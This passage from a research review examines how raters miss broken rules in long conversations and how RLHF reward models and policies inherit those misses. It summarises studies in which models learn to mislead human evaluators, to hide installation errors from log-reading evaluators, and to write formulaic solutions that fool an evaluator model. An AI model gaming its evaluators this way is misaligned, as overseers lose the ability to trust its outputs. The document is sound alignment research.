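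*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports similar instability in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers examined cases where one person scored the same response to the same prompt differently at different times. They attributed only one case, or 2%, to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The other categories were no real opinion, an opinion formed on the spot, and measurement artefacts.

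Calculating the preference from separate scores gives raters less freedom to ignore a contradiction. For InterMT, Chen and colleagues derived preference labels from workers' nine scores, one of which was for context awareness. Consistency then always carries some weight, but possibly not much. If all nine scores counted equally, a conversation that lost two points for context awareness could make them up with one extra point on each of two other scales. The calculation also misses any contradiction that the rater didn't notice.

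Better conditions for raters may help them notice errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of collecting human preferences to improve a reward model. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the model's score by 0.4 points, while labels from raters who also had search engines and language models raised it by 3.2 points. The 0.4 may be no improvement at all, because the study allowed for differences of up to 0.6 points between its datasets. The paper doesn't report which kinds of error the better-equipped raters caught.

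Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, offer a design that could separate noticing an error from penalising it. They generated pairs of conversations about the same reference documents and planted one fault in a single turn of one conversation. The fault might be a later turn that contradicts an earlier claim by shifting a qualifier, or a response that plausibly answers the question but breaks an instruction given at the start. In the other conversation, the system handles a similar situation correctly. To get credit, a judge must correctly pick the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the kind of fault.

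So far Tang and colleagues have used the test to rank 21 model judges. The weaker judges tended to name the same kind of fault whatever the conversation contained. People checked the answer key for some of the items, but they didn't take the test as raters.

With human raters, the test would sort each judgement into one of four groups.

| | Prefers the clean conversation | Prefers the faulty conversation |
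|---|---|---|
| Finds the planted fault | Noticed it and marked it down | Noticed it but thought other qualities mattered more |
| Doesn't find it | Chose by chance, for other reasons or from vague unease | Missed it, or sensed something wrong and discounted it |

The share of judgements in the top row estimates d in the formula above, and the share of that row's judgements that fall in the left column estimates w. Lucky guesses would rarely distort the result, because a rater guessing among five system turns and seven possible faults would get both right once in 35 attempts. Researchers should collect the preference before asking about the fault, because looking for errors first may change the scores. If raters who couldn't find the fault still preferred the clean conversation clearly more than half the time, their preference labels would reflect some contradictions they couldn't name.

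## What missed errors teach a reward model and a policy

A rater who misses a contradiction labels the conversation as if it had none. A reward model trained on many such labels may penalise contradictions too weakly, or even score a contradictory response above a consistent one. No published study appears to trace this effect from real raters' misses to a trained policy. There are theories of the effect and experiments on parts of the process, and a small worked example helps interpret them.

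### Two desserts

Suppose raters choose between two versions of turn 12 in Rosa's conversation. Response A is a plain pear crumble without nuts, so it keeps the rule from turn 1. Response B is the almond tart, which breaks the rule but sounds more delicious. Let g be B's lead over A, on the Bradley–Terry scale, for a rater who isn't thinking about the allergy. A rater who notices the almonds subtracts c from B's score, and each rater notices with probability d. Then

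P(A preferred) = d·σ(c − g) + (1 − d)·σ(−g)

The first term covers the raters who notice the error, for whom A leads by c − g, and the second covers the rest, for whom A trails by g. Setting g = 0 gives the earlier formula, in which raters who noticed nothing chose at random.

If c = 2 and g = 0.8, which are invented numbers, then 77% of the raters who notice the almonds choose the crumble, but only 31% of those who don't. If 90% of raters notice, 72% of all raters choose the crumble. If 30% notice, only 45% choose it, and most labels favour the tart.

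With enough labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits a gap of ln(P / (1 − P)) between the two scores. If the gap is positive, the crumble has the higher score.

| Raters who notice (d) | Choose A, g = 0 | Fitted gap, g = 0 | Choose A, g = 0.8 | Fitted gap, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | +2.00 | 77% | +1.20 |
| 90% | 84% | +1.68 | 72% | +0.96 |
| 60% | 73% | +0.99 | 59% | +0.34 |
| 30% | 61% | +0.47 | 45% | −0.21 |
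| 0% | 50% | 0 | 31% | −0.80 |

When the two desserts are equally appealing, misses shrink the gap but never change its sign. When the tart is more appealing, the gap falls from its true value of +1.20 and turns negative once d drops below about 0.41. In general, the preference flips at

d* = (½ − σ(−g)) / (σ(c − g) − σ(−g))

With c still at 2, d* is 0.18 for g = 0.3 and 0.77 for g = 1.6. If g is greater than c, even raters who notice the almonds usually prefer the tart, so better detection can't fix the labels.

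Training the policy can exaggerate a small reward gap. Developers commonly train the policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose the starting model writes the crumble and the tart equally often. If the tart's reward is 0.21 higher and β = 0.1, the trained policy would write the tart 89% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes the danger of policy optimisation amplifying a reward model's errors.

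### Old rules, false alarms and persuasive wording

g is probably often positive, because an instruction rules out some responses that people would otherwise like. For instance, in the task about quarantining medicines, the reply that broke the rule contained the full table the user had just asked for.

If raters notice broken rules less often when the rule is older, their labels also teach the wrong priorities. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one breaks an old rule and the other breaks a recent one. Each violation lowers a response's reward by c = 2, but raters notice the recent one 90% of the time and the old one 30% of the time, independently. About 73% of raters would prefer the response that breaks the old rule, and the reward model would fit a reward gap of about +0.99 in its favor where the true gap is 0. These detection rates are invented too.

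False alarms weaken the labels further. Let f be the probability that a rater wrongly sees a violation in A and subtracts c from its score. If g = 0, then

P(A preferred) = ½ + (d − f)·(σ(c) − ½)

Only the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matters here, so raters who flag clean and faulty responses equally often teach nothing about the rule. With g = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the share choosing the crumble falls from 72% to 68% at d = 0.9, and from 45% to 42% at d = 0.3. The preference flips at a detection rate of 0.49 instead of 0.41.

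The model treats d and g as independent, but they may not be. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked assertive responses more and reported fewer misrepresentations in them. If confident wording raised g from 0.8 to 1.0 and lowered d from 50% to 35%, the share of raters choosing the crumble would fall from 54% to 43%.

### Random noise and one-sided mistakes

Reward models tolerate a lot of noise in their labels if the mistakes are random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some training pairs and reports that the models' accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The models did become less confident, with predicted preferences moving towards 50%.

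*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeats the test on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner than accuracy fell. For a model based on DeBERTa, the gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and for one based on Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 33%. A model trained on pure noise ranked responses by length instead of scoring them at random.

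Missed errors differ from these swaps because they always favour the reply with the error. If all raters noticed the almonds but 30% of their labels were then swapped at random, 61% of the labels would still favour the crumble. If 70% of raters missed the almonds, only 45% of the labels would favour it, and a reward model would learn to prefer the other reply.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about biases that depend on a rater's state while labelling. These biases push labels in one direction, concentrate on certain prompts, and can affect many raters at once if they work under the same conditions. Standard training doesn't remove them, and a larger dataset may not either. Missed constraints fit this description if long transcripts lead most raters to skim the same turns. The paper bases its argument on earlier research into noisy labels, not on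 an experiment with tired raters.

Estimates of the noise in real datasets don't show which mistakes are one-sided. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 125,334 of HH-RLHF's 321,600 pairs, or 39%, are noisy. Disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so some of this noise may reflect reasonable differences in taste.

Some new training methods try to find the wrong labels. Several start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests DPO on labels whose chance of being wrong varies by item, and finds that its performance drops quickly as wrong labels increase. A variant that estimates each label's chance of being wrong holds up much better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to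 suspicious labels. This method works best when the wrong labels concern clear-cut choices, and the paper concludes that no method can undo wrong labels on close calls.

These methods may do little for violations that most raters miss. A method that looks for labels that disagree with most others can identify a few careless raters. At d = 0.3, however, the labels that correctly favour the crumble are in the minority, so the method may flag them as mistakes. To prevent this, it would need other information, such as pairs that careful raters have checked.

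### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general version of the problem, in which an evaluator judges an AI system without seeing everything it did. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they did see, and prefers the outcome that seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good an outcome looks to the evaluator (G_obs) instead of its true value (G).

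They define two errors for each outcome. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Compared with the truly best policy, a policy trained on G_obs can go wrong in two ways:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it looks better to the evaluator, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates it less, but its true value is lower, because it spends effort on making a good impression.

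Lang and colleagues assume that each outcome always produces the same observations and that the truly best policy isn't also best by G_obs. They prove that a policy that is best by G_obs but not by G must then do at least one of these things. "Deceptive" refers to the evaluator's false beliefs, so the proof doesn't require the system to intend anything.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation may leave a clean log. If the evaluator trusts clean logs too readily, training favours hiding the errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant switches on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tedious. If the evaluator is too suspicious when there is no message, training favours detailed logging.

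A rater who never scrolls up is in a similar position, because they don't see the early turns. The almond tart would then be a case of deceptive inflation. A system that said in every reply that it was still avoiding nuts might be overjustifying, if the reminders made the conversation worse. But the reminders would also help raters check whether it followed the rule, so they might be worth the extra words. The proof doesn't cover the dessert model exactly, since there some raters can see the violation and others can't, even though they read the same response.

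Lang and colleagues then found that a developer who models the evaluator's beliefs correctly can sometimes recover the true values from the feedback. In other cases, several sets of values would produce the same choices, and no amount of feedback can distinguish them. They tried the correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback there should have been ambiguous. Their analysis of the failures also applies to DPO, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

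### Learning from the errors that raters caught

A reward model usually reads the whole transcript, including the turn the rater forgot. It might therefore learn from the errors raters caught to penalize breaking a user's rule, even when raters missed it.

The dessert model shows when this could work. Suppose half of the violations break a recent rule, with d = 0.9, and half break an old one, with d = 0.3. Overall, 59% of labels then favour the response that kept the rule. A reward model that can't distinguish old rules from recent ones, or treats them alike, will fit a gap of +0.34 for both. That gap is too small, but it has the right sign even for the old rules, where the labels alone would give −0.21. In this example, the fitted gap has the right sign as long as more than about a fifth of the violations break a recent rule.

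The reward model is trained to predict labels, and it predicts them better if it distinguishes old rules from recent ones, fitting +0.96 for recent rules and −0.21 for old ones. More data makes that distinction easier to learn, so it can make the reward model worse at judging whether rules were followed. The same holds for any feature that predicts which errors raters miss, such as confident wording or a rule mentioned only in passing. Generalising from caught errors therefore depends on the reward model learning to recognise violations without learning which ones raters tend to miss.

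*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same problem for a system that answers questions. An evaluator who can't observe the truth can at best reward answers that match their own best guess. A system that learns to match those guesses is an "evaluation simulator". It answers correctly only when the evaluator is right.

A developer who knows what raters overlook could correct for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator who judges behaviour by its features, each with a value, and whose beliefs about those features can be wrong even after seeing everything. This covers a rater who has the full transcript but misses the almonds. In the dessert model, the tart's relevant features are that it breaks a rule (−2) and is more appealing (+0.8), so its true value relative to the crumble is −1.2.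 A rater who believes no rule was broken gives it +0.8.

Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. The rater's +0.8 would then count as praise for an appealing dessert that broke no rule. The developer could learn the penalty for a violation from comparisons in which raters noticed it, then apply that penalty to the violations they missed. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if the evaluator's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments on language models, though they suggest using one to estimate what evaluators believe.

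The correction needs a good estimate of the detection rate, d. Suppose 45% of raters chose the crumble, g is 0.8 and the true d is 0.3. A developer who solves the formula for the crumble's lead among attentive raters gets the correct 1.2 with the true d, but 0.64 with d = 0.4 and 6.1 with d = 0.2. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but an error of ten percentage points isn't small enough here.

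### Tests of reward models on long conversations

*CompliBench*, the customer-service benchmark, found that existing reward models do badly at spotting broken rules in conversations. Some models scored the conversation up to each reply, and others judged each reply against the company's guidelines. None got more than 38% of whole conversations right in any of the benchmark's subject areas. One model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored up to 97% for guideline accuracy, which here apparently means passing replies that broke no rule, but it detected fewer than half of the violations. Another, internlm2-1.8b-reward, detected up to 96% of violations but had very low guideline accuracy.

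The paper attributes the models' poor results to their training data, which consists mostly of preferences about single turns. The test doesn't establish this cause, because reward models learn to rank responses, and converting their scores into verdicts of compliant or not may be a poor use of them. The test also doesn't show whether raters had missed violations in the training data or whether the data contained few.

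In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the training data but not the kind of model. They started with the Skywork preference collection, in which most pairs contain a single turn or differ only in the last one. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant for up to five turns in two versions of the same conversation. In one version, a hidden prompt made the assistant's replies worse at every turn, for example by ignoring a constraint or contradicting an earlier reply. This produced about 31,000 pairs, which they added to about 73,000 original ones.

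Li and colleagues then compared reward models trained with and without the extra pairs. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and a reward model chose one to continue the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that the model trained on the extra pairs led to better conversations, and its advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. That model did no worse on a test of single responses.

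This result suggests that reward models can learn to judge consistency across turns if their labels reflect it. It doesn't show that they can learn this from raters who miss errors, because the researchers decided in advance which conversation was worse. Gemini also wrote the extra pairs and judged the results, so the new model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. With only three turns and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the conversations are too short to show how reward models handle instructions given much earlier.

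The conversation pairs from Tang and colleagues could support a more direct test. Their generator must keep the faulty turn similar to the others in tone and length so that a judge can't recognise it by its style, which keeps g near zero in the dessert model. Researchers could give the faulty conversation a more pleasing style, have raters label the pairs, and train a reward model on the labels. Because the answer key would identify the violations that raters missed, the reward model's scores on new pairs would show whether it had learned the rule or learned to overlook the same violations as the raters.

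### Selecting against an imperfect checker

An experiment with DECODE's contradiction detector shows how errors that a checker misses can remain in the replies it helps select. Nie and colleagues had the chatbot BlenderBot generate several candidate replies and used the detector to re-rank them. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had originally contradicted itself. The table shows how often the detector and people found contradictions in the final replies.

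| How the chatbot chose its reply | Detector: ordinary | Detector: re-ranked | People: ordinary | People: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 38.1% | 22.7% | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling, 40 candidates | 29.0% | 1.1% | 31.8% | 25.6% |

With 40 sampled candidates, re-ranking removed nearly all the contradictions the detector found but only about a fifth of those people found. At least 24.5% of the re-ranked replies must have been contradictions that people noticed and the detector missed. Re-ranking was less effective with beam search because its candidates tended to be small variations on the same sentence.

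Part of the gap between the 1.1% of replies that the detector marked as contradictory and the 25.6% that people did is expected, because any checker that misses errors lets some through. If the detector had caught 74% of contradictions, as it did in whole conversations, choosing a reply that it passed would have left contradictions in about 12% of replies. The rest of the gap may have arisen because the detector was less accurate on these difficult conversations, because people raised false alarms, or because choosing the reply with the lowest score favoured contradictions that the detector couldn't recognise. Nie and colleagues warn that the 1.1% is too optimistic because the same detector selected and graded the replies.

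The study used human judgments as the standard, not as the source of errors, and kept the chatbot's weights fixed, so it did not test training on human labels. A model has more time during training to find what a checker misses, so the gap could be larger then.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, trained a chatbot on DECODE's contradictions. Their method lowers the probability of each word in a contradictory reply relative to a high-probability alternative. The share of the chatbot's replies that a classifier judged free of contradictions rose from 79.3% to 95.3%, and reached 96.5% when the researchers also trained on automatically labelled new replies from the chatbot. Explicit labels can evidently teach a model to avoid the contradictions a classifier recognises. Adolphs and colleagues did not have people check the replies for contradictions, and Nie and colleagues'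 experiment suggests that people would have found more than the classifier did.

Longer training can also lead a model to exploit its judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model solving reasoning problems earned rewards when an evaluator model answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic solutions that led the evaluator to answer "yes" even when they were wrong. Including correct answers for either 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A developer might get a similar benefit by mixing in conversations whose rules a program can check, though nobody appears to have tried this as a remedy for raters' misses.

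### When training makes people worse judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the clearest claim that RLHF exploits human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

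People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and ten minutes for a program. The table shows their detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they did not accept. Each comparison uses problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF | Change in outputs accepted as correct |
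|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% | +14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people accepted more of their outputs. In the dessert model, d would then fall during training, so later labels would be worse than early ones.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model often argued inconsistently for wrong answers. In one example, it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which gave the error away. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. This observation is qualitative, but it suggests that training can remove the contradictions people catch without fixing the underlying mistake. If so, fewer visible contradictions would be poor evidence of a better model.

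Flaws in the setup may explain much of the result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, reports from an examination of the code that the reward models never saw the passages the questions were about. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could only learn to give answers that sounded right.

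Researchers repeated the experiment with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, which had been the sign of exploitation. That sign was also absent when they used the newer model with incomplete passages, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say whether evaluators would still have become worse at judging the outputs. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

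The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They also pointed out that training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

Both sides' arguments matter for forgotten constraints. A reward model that can't see the passage resembles a rater who doesn't go back to turn 1, so the original setup may fairly represent hurried raters. But a reward model in an ordinary chat can read turn 1. The critics' replication weakly supports the idea that a reward model with the full text can favour correct answers even when it learned from imperfect human preferences. The support is weak because the critics changed several things at once and because questions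 about a passage have a correct answer that a capable model can check.

Other evidence that training exploits people's weaknesses is more limited. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research suggesting that a strong model can do well on qualities that weaker supervisors judge reliably while sacrificing qualities they can't track. It also warns that policies adapt when oversight improves. Showing raters a list of the rules in force would help them catch broken rules, but training might then shift the errors to something not on the list.

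### Other reasons why models forget

None of this research links a policy's forgotten constraints to raters who missed earlier violations. Instruction-following benchmarks show that models do break rules set earlier in a dialogue, but several other causes could explain this.

The simplest explanation is a lack of long conversations in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that people take much longer to compare two long conversations than two replies, so widely used datasets contain few such comparisons. Pairs that differ only in the last turn, like the two desserts, can still teach a model to obey an old rule, but only if the conversation contains such a rule and one of the replies breaks it. If few pairs meet both conditions, the reward model mostly learns what makes a reply pleasing, and it will prefer the tart even if raters caught every violation they saw.

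A model may also remember a rule and break it anyway, as the title *Models Recall What They Violate* suggests. Better memory would not help in that case, but a stronger penalty for violations might. Models may also copy violations from their own earlier replies, and raters may notice a violation and forgive it.

Researchers could separate missed errors from most of these causes by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which only one of two groups of raters sees a list of the rules in force. Both groups would choose between the same pairs of responses to long conversations, with rules introduced at different distances from the final response. Researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels, starting from the same model, and count how often each policy broke old and recent rules. Because the training conversations would be identical, their length couldn't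 explain a difference between the policies. The list might also make raters treat violations more seriously, so researchers would have to ask both groups afterwards which violations they had noticed. If the policy trained on the unaided raters' labels broke more rules, and broke the old ones most often, missed errors would be a likely cause. If both policies broke rules equally often, something else would probably be the cause.
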